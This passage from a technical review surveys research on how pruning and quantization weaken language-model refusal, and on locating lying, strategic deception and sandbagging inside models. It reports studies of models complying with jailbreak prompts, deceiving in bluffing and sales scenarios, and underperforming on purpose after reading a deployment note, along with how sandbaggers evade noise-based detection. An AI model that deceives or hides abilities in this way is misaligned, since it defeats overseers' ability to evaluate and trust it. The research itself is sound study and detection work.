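Depth pruning does more obvious damage. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested it on four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They scored each layer by how much it turns the residual stream, averaged over sample text:

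$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)$$

A layer whose output points the same way as its input scores zero. Removing the lowest-scoring layers reduced the models' refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. The Llama and OLMo models each lost two of 16 layers, SmolLM2 lost four of 24 and Qwen lost seven of 28.

The models lost even more of their ability in mathematics and function calling (asking an outside program for something in the required format) than they lost of refusal. They kept at most 7% of their original score in mathematics and 5% in function calling. A phrase list identified the refusals, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 sampled replies. But nobody checked whether the replies that weren't refusals were harmful, and some may have been too incoherent to help anyone. The results resemble those for set C in the invented example, where refusal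 fell because of general damage.

Engineers usually retrain a model briefly after depth pruning. Dhoka and colleagues did this with about a million tokens of examples, using answers that the original model wrote. When they divided the examples evenly among six subjects, one of which was safety, a safety score returned to between 96% and 104% of its original value. This score averages the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers.

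The combined score can hide a large loss of refusal. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones, for a score of 73 out of 100. After pruning and retraining without any safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones, for a score of 72. When the retraining data included safety examples, the model also reproduced the original's over-refusal, refusing 59% of harmless requests.

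Retraining restored Qwen's original pattern of refusals when the training examples included that pattern. The examples could have taught the model to refuse again, so this does not show that the refusal mechanism survived the pruning. A further 3.48 million tokens of training mainly improved the model's performance in mathematics.

### Protecting refusal during pruning

Engineers can try to spare the parts a model uses to refuse when they prune it, instead of repairing it afterwards. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that removes *channels*, which are whole columns of a weight matrix. The method chooses the channels while the model is running and makes a new selection for different inputs.

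Their version runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead and records how active each channel is. It then compares this pattern with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If the input looks harmful, the method protects the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total. It chooses the other channels to keep by the usual ranking, so the number of channels removed does not change.

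With 30% of the channels removed from the pruned matrices, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of test prompts with this protection and 38% without it. Removing channels at random left refusal at 32%. The advertised 50% improvement is the relative gain from 38% to 57% in Llama-2. The gains in the other two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, were 37% and 13%.

The pruned model matched the unpruned Llama-2's decisions 74% of the time with protection and 62% without it, so protection did not fully restore the original behaviour. Patel and colleagues say they preserve "alignment-critical circuits", but they selected channels by activity and did not trace connections between them. A channel can be active on harmful prompts because it helps the model read them, without having any special role in refusal. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen channels would have tested whether the selection mattered.

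### The same number of bits, opposite effects

Kaya compared three chat models with copies quantized to 4 bits by round-to-nearest. In one test, Kaya forced each reply to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the other, the models replied freely to 400 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the change in compliance after quantization, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
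|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the rise of 6.2 points and the fall of 10.3 are statistically significant. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful reply once it had begun. The increase was 19.4 points when measured with human labels, though with a wide margin of error. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became harder to jailbreak, with compliance falling from 45.0% to 34.8%. Because these shifts occurred in different tests, they don't show that the two models respond in opposite ways to the same requests.

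Changing the format can remove the effect even at the same number of bits. A round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B with 5 bits per weight complied 4.1 points more often in the forced-start test, but a Q4_K_M copy of the same size showed no shift, and neither did a Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-3B. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen but not the one in Llama.

Audits of different models might disagree because each model responds in its own way to any disturbance of its weights. Alternatively, the outcome might depend on how each format rounds the weights. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the effect of rounding with that of another perturbation the same size as the rounding error.

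## Does the damage from quantization show where refusal is stored?

If a quantized model refuses less, that does not by itself show that rounding has damaged a fragile part of the model on which refusal depends, because any large enough disturbance of the weights might weaken refusal. Kaya tested this possibility with matched perturbations, which here are fake rounding errors of the same size as the real ones.

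### Fake rounding errors

Suppose 4-bit rounding turns a weight of 0.37 into 0.40, an error of +0.03. Kaya's *mirror* model subtracts the error instead of adding it, so the weight becomes 0.34. Doubling the error gives 0.43 and halving it gives 0.385. The same applies to every weight the 4-bit copy rounds, so the mirror model is exactly as far from the original as the 4-bit copy, in the opposite direction.

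Two other kinds of fake error are random. A *shuffled* model has the same errors as rounding produces, but randomly rearranged within each group of 64 weights. In a *Gaussian* model, the errors are drawn from a bell curve and scaled so that each row of a matrix changes by the same overall amount as under rounding.

If a model responds the same way to any disturbance of this size, all of these versions should shift refusal in the same direction as the 4-bit copy. If the pattern of errors matters, the mirror should shift refusal the other way, and the shifts from the random versions should average about zero.

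### How reliable are the two shifts?

Kaya applied the full set of controls to the two significant shifts: Qwen2.5-3B complied more often after a forced start, and Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreak prompts.

Even establishing these shifts takes care, because the label on a single reply is unstable. Rerunning the same uncompressed model gave identical text every time, but only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' forced-start replies matched the original's exactly. At 4 bits, the judge model's label changed on 8% to 19% of prompts, about twice as many as at 8 bits. Many of these replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so one different early word can change whether the rest complies or refuses. Sampling, in which the model chooses words partly at random, has a similar effect. Two sampled runs of the original Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, and the original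 and the 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%.

An 8-bit copy is therefore a useful control, though not perfectly neutral. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), rounding two models to 8 bits changed about 1% of their decisions, while restarting one program changed none.

Because single labels are unstable, Kaya gave both versions of a model the same prompts and counted the changes in each direction. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 got a compliant answer only from the original Llama and 13 only from the 4-bit copy, so compliance fell by 41 prompts, or 10.3 percentage points. If rounding were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. The 8-bit copy showed no significant change.

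Kaya first noticed this effect on 200 other prompts, where the fall was 14.5 points. On those prompts, Qwen3-4B also seemed to comply 10 points more often after quantization, but the increase shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is less certain. The judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's, a rise of 6.2 points. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without seeing which version had written each reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels gave a rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

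The judge and the human rater agreed on 78% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 81% of Llama's and 90% of Qwen3-4B's. Cohen's kappa was between 0.50 and 0.60, and in two of the models it fell below the minimum Kaya set in advance. Much of the disagreement concerned replies cut off at the 128-token limit, which affected 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B. Many of these replies began with something like a refusal, then started to comply. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver, while the judge tended to do so only if it contained the harmful content itself.

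The human estimate is also imprecise because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 prompts for which the judge had classified neither of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful. Each of those 25 represents about 16 prompts, so changing one label can move the estimate by nearly three points. With Llama Guard as a second judge, the measured rise was 11.0 points. The direction of the shift is therefore much better established than its size.

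General damage does not explain the two shifts. Of the three models, Llama lost the least ability to predict ordinary text at 4 bits, yet it had the largest shift on jailbreaks. It had not become better at recognizing harm either, because its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points.

### What the controls show

The table gives the change in compliance for each version, in percentage points.

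| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

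In both models, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the error, and the estimated shift changed sign when the error did. Neither mirror result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the result for the real 4-bit copy. The shifts from the random versions averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that the pattern of the rounding error, not just its size, sets the direction of each shift.

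The half-size error in Llama already lowered compliance by 5.8 points, but it barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably miss it.

However, the individual random versions vary widely around these averages. One Gaussian version of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and two of the shuffled versions complied at least 6 points less often. The six random shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points in Llama, so the real 4-bit copy is less than two standard deviations from their average. In Qwen2.5-3B, it is nearly three standard deviations away. Kaya's confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between random errors, and six random versions are too few to show that real rounding is unusual. 4-bit rounding may shift refusal simply because every pattern of errors this large does so by some amount.

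Llama may also have a mild tendency to comply less when perturbed. By Kaya's estimate, up to a third of the shift in its compliance does not reverse when the error is reversed. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points, even though the two formats' errors have a typical cosine similarity of only 0.07.

### Why the controls cannot find a location

A simple approximation accounts for most of the results in the table. If the change to each weight is small, the shift in compliance is roughly

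$$\Delta \approx \sum_i g_i E_i$$

where $E_i$ is the error in weight $i$ and $g_i$ is how strongly compliance responds to that weight. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Random errors, which are as likely to push one way as the other, average to zero.

The same approximation explains why these controls cannot show where refusal is stored. Suppose a model has two layers of one weight each, with errors of +0.03 and −0.02. If compliance depends only on the first weight, with $g_1 = -100$, the shift is −3 points. If it depends on both, with $g_1 = -40$ and $g_2 = 90$, the shift is −1.2 − 1.8, which is also −3. Mirroring the errors gives +3 and doubling them gives −6 in both cases. The results would therefore be identical whether refusal was localized in one layer or distributed across both.

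Kaya's controls changed 253 weight matrices at once in Qwen2.5-3B and 197 in Llama. Kaya attributes each shift "to the whole perturbation, not to particular layers".

Kaya also measured how far each version moved the residual stream along the refusal direction just before the reply. In the forced-start test, rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal by 0.80, consistent with its rise in compliance. But rounding moved it further, by 1.42, on the jailbreak prompts, where compliance did not change significantly. One Gaussian version also moved by 0.66 with little change in behaviour. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, movement and compliance were not significantly correlated (−0.44).

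In Llama the correlation was −0.54 and just significant, but compliance fell most in the build with doubled errors, which had moved away from refusal. A change along the refusal direction therefore does not predict which builds will refuse less. Kadadekar likewise found the direction almost unchanged in builds that had lost most of their refusals.

### Do the closest decisions break first?

Some refusals may be fragile because the model was already close to complying. The *decision margin* measures how close it was, as the gap between the scores of two options, such as refusing and complying. The sign of the margin shows which option the model chooses.

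According to Kaya, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* and found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise. Their formula for the new margin is

$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

with $c$ usually below one. Shrinking alone can't change a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. But it leaves less room for the offset $b$. If $c$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.2, a margin of 2 becomes 1.4, while a margin of 0.1 becomes −0.12 and the decision flips.

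The formula may not apply to every kind of model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) fitted it to an encoder, a model that makes a decision in a single pass instead of writing text. At 4 bits the margins shifted down by 0.43 on average, with a random spread of 1.30, but they did not shrink ($c$ was 1.01). Decisions with small margins were still the most likely to flip.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat rounding as pure noise. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in a margin, the chance of a flip is

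$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half of $\sigma$ flips 31% of the time, and a margin of three times $\sigma$ about once in 700.

They tested this on reward models, which score replies to train other models or select their output. In one reward model, 4-bit rounding flipped 119 of 2,985 decisions, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy hardly changed. In the main tests, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below twice $\sigma$. The formula predicted too many flips overall in all 30 of those settings. It predicted too few for some judges that write out their verdicts. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did.

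Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, applied a noise model to refusal. Kaya reports that they compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors, using margins for the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, but the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. Razan and Shivam did not score full replies or build controls from the real rounding error.

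Margins may also explain why audits that use openly harmful requests often find little change in refusal. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusal stayed intact at low precision while bias in open-ended answers grew worse. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, but *QuantiBias* argues that refusals of openly harmful requests survive because training has given them wide margins. By contrast, the original Llama complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, so many of its decisions on them were probably close.

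*Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* also supports the role of uncertainty. Across 50 quantized models, it found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. The researchers also intervened with preference training, and concluded that uncertainty causes the changes.

Noise can even produce a net fall in refusal. Suppose a model barely refuses 100 prompts and barely complies with 40, and noise flips a fifth of each group. The model loses 20 refusals and gains 8. This can happen without any special refusal weights, as long as there are more close refusals than close compliances. It is unlikely to be the main cause of Kaya's two shifts, because the random errors would then have produced similar ones. But a behaviour with small margins will break early under compression, however many weights it depends on.

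The inputs on which quantization causes the largest errors also seem to depend more on the model than on the rounding method. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on ordinary text. This is compatible with Kaya's results, since two methods can affect the same inputs but shift the outcomes in different directions.

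### Adding noise without quantizing

Adding random noise to a model's activations can weaken its safety behaviour without any rounding, as Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) showed in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*. But Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that random changes to the weights, within a certain range, left average safety intact.

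Neither result shows what rounding noise of the same size would do, because neither team matched its noise to a quantizer's error. Quantization also produces the same weight errors for every token and request, so they can repeatedly shift activations in the same direction, whereas random activation noise need not have a consistent direction. Gong and colleagues (2024) matched the size of the errors but measured general performance, not refusal. They found that artificial noise and real quantization had similar effects in some model families and different effects in others.

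### Does a quantized model still recognize danger?

Compression could impair a model's ability to recognize a harmful request, or only its response to one. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recognition before the model writes anything. They used a *Jacobian lens* to estimate which words an internal state makes available for later output. At the last token of the prompt, they counted how many of the lens's top 100 words at each layer related to refusal, risk or illegality.

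Their danger score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more of these words than a randomly chosen harmless request that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 is chance. The 4-bit scores below are calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Danger score, original | Danger score, 4-bit | Harmful replies, original (%) | Harmful replies, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
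| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4 | 87.5 |

At 8 bits, the danger score changed by at most about 0.01. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably only in the smallest model, but that model gave slightly fewer harmful replies. In the three ordinary Qwen models, words associated with compliance became relatively more common on harmful requests. The share of harmful replies did not rise in any of the six models, although Prosvirnin and colleagues call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models.

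The model may still have recognized danger after the refusal direction was removed, despite its low score. The word list mixes signs of danger with signs of refusal, which other studies have found to be separate signals, so a model that recognizes harm but has no tendency to refuse could score poorly. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding raised this model's score by partly undoing the edit that had removed refusal.

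They also compared the layers in which the words best separated harmful from harmless requests. In four of the six models, the sets of layers before and after 4-bit rounding had a Jaccard index above 0.9. The signal stayed in nearly the same layers, but this doesn't show that those layers cause refusal. Prosvirnin and colleagues make the same point. They also write that restoring the original weights in a few layers, chosen by the refusal direction instead of the danger score, noticeably changed a 4-bit model's behaviour.

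### Quantizing one layer at a time

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, came closer to testing where refusal is stored. They left the weights unchanged and rounded the *KV cache*, the stored vectors that attention uses to access earlier tokens. In a related paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, they describe this as a "controlled probe" of where the refusal directions are.

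Researchers rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and measured the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | Layers | Largest loss from a single layer (%) | Layers with a loss above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 68.8 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 34.2 | 12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 23.5 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 5.4 | 0 |

The Qwen result may reflect general damage to the model rather than where refusal is stored. Rounding the whole cache to 4 bits removed 90.3% of the model's refusals, and keeping the first two layers at full precision reduced that loss to 1.9%, which looks like localization. But the model was already failing generally at 6 bits, where its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so protecting the two layers may have preserved its abilities in general, including refusal.

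Mistral gives better evidence of a loss specific to refusal. At 4 bits it lost 15.2% of its refusals while predicting text almost as well as before. But its sensitivity was spread over 12 layers. Xu and colleagues also counted lost refusals but not new ones, so some of that 15.2% could come from unstable labels and would be offset if new refusals were counted.

The scan has another weakness as a test of location, because the same number of bits produces different amounts of error in different layers. As with weights, unusually large values make the rounding coarser. Giving each channel (one coordinate of the stored vectors) its own scale cut the loss from Qwen's most sensitive layer by about half without changing the number of bits. A layer can therefore seem important to refusal partly because it receives more error.

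A layer-by-layer version of Kaya's experiment would avoid some of these problems. It would add the real rounding error to one layer's weights at a time, then restore the 4-bit model to full precision one layer at a time. The two tests could disagree if layers compensate for one another or if damage in one layer matters only alongside damage in another. Each layer would also need its own mirror and many shuffled versions, and comparisons between layers would have to account for differences in error size.

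The number of prompts would be a serious obstacle. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest shift that a paired test can reliably detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it is about

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $\rho$ the share of labels that change. In Kaya's jailbreak test, 67 of 400 labels changed, so the smallest detectable shift was about 5.7 points. That would be enough to find one layer responsible for most of Llama's 10.3-point fall. But if all 28 layers contributed equally, each would account for less than 0.4 points. Assuming that rounding one layer still changed 10% of the labels, detecting its contribution would take about 58,000 prompts, before any allowance for testing 28 layers.

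Measuring the margin between refusal words and compliant words would require fewer prompts, because it detects changes too small to alter the label. But a layer that changes this margin might still have little effect on compliance, as with the 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues removed from Qwen3-4B.

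## Can honesty be located in the same way?

You can tell from a reply whether a model refused, but not whether it lied. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have learned the wrong fact, or it may be following an instruction to lie. Papers on "truthfulness" often merge four things: whether a model has the correct information, whether it gives that information when asked, whether it gives false answers on instruction, and whether it hides an ability during a test, called *sandbagging*. Damaging a model can change one of these without changing the others. Removing stored facts makes a model less accurate but not dishonest, and a model that can no longer follow instructions will seem more honest when told to lie.

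Scores for honesty also depend on what a model has learned and whether it evades questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the usual test, has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In the original experiments, the best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. But a model that repeats a misconception may simply have learned it from its training text. Evasion can also raise a model's score, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

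Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separate lying from error by asking the same question with and without an instruction to lie:

$$P(\text{error}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{plain question}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{told to lie})$$

If a model answers correctly 95% of the time when asked plainly and 4% of the time when told to lie, its error rate is 5% and its lying rate is 96%. The large gap shows that it usually has the correct answer but gives a wrong one when told to lie.

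### Twelve heads for lying on request

Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first removed the output of the MLPs at the fixed markers between the user's request and the reply, five layers at a time. Doing this in roughly the first half of the network made the model tell the truth even when it was instructed to lie. It had much less effect when the model was instructed to tell the truth. Around layers 11 and 12, stopping the markers from attending to words such as "lie" also disrupted lying.

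They then searched for individual attention heads, using questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% when told to lie. They searched greedily, first finding the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head whose removal reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. Setting 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero reduced the lying rate to about the rate of ordinary error.

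The critical part is small, but the task was narrow. The questions had one-word answers, and the evidence for longer answers is a single example, in which the model described Jeff Bezos correctly after 20 heads were zeroed. Huan and colleagues compared zeroing the 12 heads with leaving the model intact, but not with zeroing random sets of 12. Their scan of two layers, one head at a time, does suggest that most heads matter little for lying, and they found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They checked general knowledge only for a different intervention, which added a direction for honesty to the residual stream and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points.

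The heads may also have more to do with following the instruction than with lying. If they carry the word "lie" forward from the prompt, removing them leaves the model with an ordinary question, which it answers correctly. Testing whether the same heads matter for other instructions, such as answering in French, would help settle this. The heads are also unlikely to be the only parts involved in lying on request, since Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reduced it by editing either of two nearly separate sets of weights.

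### When does a reasoning model commit to deception?

Models can also deceive without being told to. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception: playing a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze while paid per instruction, giving financial advice on commission, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer as the candidate. They labelled each outcome by comparing it with facts that the other party could not see. The labels are consistent but sometimes crude. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model simply failed to find that path.

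To find when a model commits to deceiving, they cut its written reasoning after sentence $k$, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it ended in deception:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive continuations}}{50}$$

If 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 30 after it, $\hat{p}$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A rise of more than 0.3 counts as a commitment. Such rises occurred in 58.2% of the deceptive traces from one model but in only 16.0% to 40.6% of those from the other three. The method therefore found no sharp turning point in much of the deception.

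Merrill and Srivastava looked for the attention heads responsible for the deceptive sentence, where there was one. They replaced the heads' activations during that sentence with activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They used the card game to choose the smallest set of heads whose replacement at least halved the average probability of the sentence's tokens, and then kept that set fixed. The table gives the reduction in this probability. "Unrelated deception" is a control that uses activations from deceptive sentences in other traces.

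| Model | Heads selected | Card game: selected heads (%) | Card game: random heads (%) | Card game: unrelated deception (%) | New situations: selected heads (%) | New situations: random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 57.6 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 12.6 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 53.2 | 13.6 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 45.5 | 2.5 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 3.1 |
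| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 75.4 | 27.9 | 67.1 | 77.3 | 28.8 |

The selected heads, between 0.8% and 8.3% of the total, matter far more than random ones, even in situations that weren't used to select them. Random heads from the same layers did little better than other random heads. These controls are more thorough than those in most studies of refusal.

One control makes the result harder to interpret. Copying in activations from unrelated deception produced more than half of the full effect in every model and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the reduction therefore comes from disturbing these heads, whether or not the new activations are honest. Merrill and Srivastava point out that their measure is sensitive to this because it tracks the probability of one exact sentence, which any mismatch in content lowers. A model that no longer writes that sentence might still write another deceptive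 one.

In a test of actual behaviour in R1-Distill Qwen-7B, pushing the same heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut lowered deception from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. This is a much smaller effect than the reduction of 57.6% might suggest, though a longer push might do more.

### Neurons for correct answers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for units whose removal makes a model less truthful. They gave six models TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false answer to choose from, and used only questions that the model answered correctly to select the units. For each unit, they estimated how much its activation raised the probability of each answer, and took the difference:

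$$D = \mathrm{Attr}_{\text{true}} - \mathrm{Attr}_{\text{false}}$$

They kept units whose difference was consistently positive and that were among the most influential on at least 40% of the questions. Their "neurons" include units in both attention modules and MLPs. The table shows accuracy after they set these units to zero. Guessing would score 50% on TruthfulQA and 25% on MMLU, which has four options.

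| Model | Neurons removed | TruthfulQA: intact (%) | TruthfulQA: random removed (%) | TruthfulQA: selected removed (%) | MMLU: intact (%) | MMLU: selected removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
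| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B gives the clearest result. Removing 37 neurons lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy from 62% to below chance, while removing 37 random ones had no effect. OLMo-2-7B already scored at chance on TruthfulQA, so it had little accuracy to lose, but removing its 655 "truth neurons" nearly destroyed its performance on MMLU. Those neurons evidently do something more general than separate truth from popular falsehood.

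The team ran no random control on MMLU or TriviaQA, and ordinary damage would also be expected to lower scores on a knowledge test. The losses on those two tests are therefore weak evidence for their claim that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. They also tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model, so we can infer little from the counts of 35 to 655 about how concentrated truthfulness is. All of these tests measure whether a model picks the correct answer, not whether it lies.

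### What compression does to truthfulness

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested quantized models on simple true-or-false statements and on TruthfulQA. At 4 bits, most models judged simple statements almost as well as before quantization. The exceptions included the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on statements joined by "and", while the GPTQ copy scored 93.4%.

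The results for Llama-3.1-8B depend heavily on the measure used. Both 2-bit copies use AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a table, but their tables differ.

| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | Simple statements (%) | Negated statements (%) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | TruthfulQA, truthful replies (%) | TruthfulQA, informative replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 38.6 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
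| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1 | 91.8 | 36.5 | 59.6 | 23.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8 | 93.4 | 36.3 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, one large table | 85.1 | 92.0 | 31.9 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, two small tables | 68.5 | 49.4 | 30.6 | 56.2 | 29.1 |

On multiple choice, the first 2-bit copy is clearly worse than the original. When it writes its own answers, it is about as truthful as the original and much more informative, so its combined score (truthfulness times informativeness) rises from 16.5 to 26.4. The score may have risen only because the copy evades fewer questions.

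Fu and colleagues also put an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction before each statement, in 18 wordings. Deceptive instructions often made the models give false verdicts, both at 16 bits and after quantization, so rounding does not seem to be the cause. The paper's abstract describes this as a weakness of quantized models, but a model that gives false answers when told to lie is following instructions.

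Their probes show more clearly that a model's activations can still distinguish true statements from false ones when the model gives the wrong verdict. The probes were simple classifiers trained on the activations for five topics and tested on a sixth. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, in both the original model and the 4-bit AWQ copy, and under both honest and deceptive instructions. This does not locate honesty, because a probe can read information that the model is not using.

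### Can noise reveal a hidden ability?

If sandbagging depends on something more fragile than the ability it hides, random damage should sometimes make a model perform *better*. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding random noise of increasing strength to the weights. Their improvement ratio is

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

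where $b$ is the intact model's accuracy and $m$ the best accuracy at any noise level. A rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5.

Models that were not sandbagging had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Those that the team had told to underperform had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3. Two models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. A simple classifier using only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models outside its training data.

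Some of the largest ratios may exaggerate how much ability the noise recovered. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the intact model scored below 10%, far worse than guessing on a four-option test. If the noise only stopped the model from deliberately choosing wrong answers, its score would rise to about 25%. Selecting the best of hundreds of noisy versions also favours those that scored well by luck, though this applies to the honest models too.

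Guessing can't explain the result for Mistral Large, because it had to work out answers to arithmetic problems. The prompt asked it to do its best, but it also saw a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two noisy versions solved all of them. Unlike the intact model, these versions did not mention the note in their reasoning. As with the lying heads, the damage may have stopped the model from acting on a piece of text rather than disabled a mechanism for deception.

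The method did worse on models built to evade detection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and a second team tried to identify the ones that sandbagged. Two of them did, both made from Llama-3.3-70B. The second team classified one model correctly at first, and two once they could retrain the models. They did not use noise, but the researchers tried it afterwards. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent, and too small to judge a single model by. Models that the researchers had only told to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2.

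The sandbaggers' training may explain the gap. The one that was hardest to spot in transcripts had learned to reproduce the output probabilities of a weaker model, so it did not need to read and obey an instruction each time. Further training on a single correct demonstration fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on the demonstrated task. But this sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

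### Where is a hidden ability blocked?

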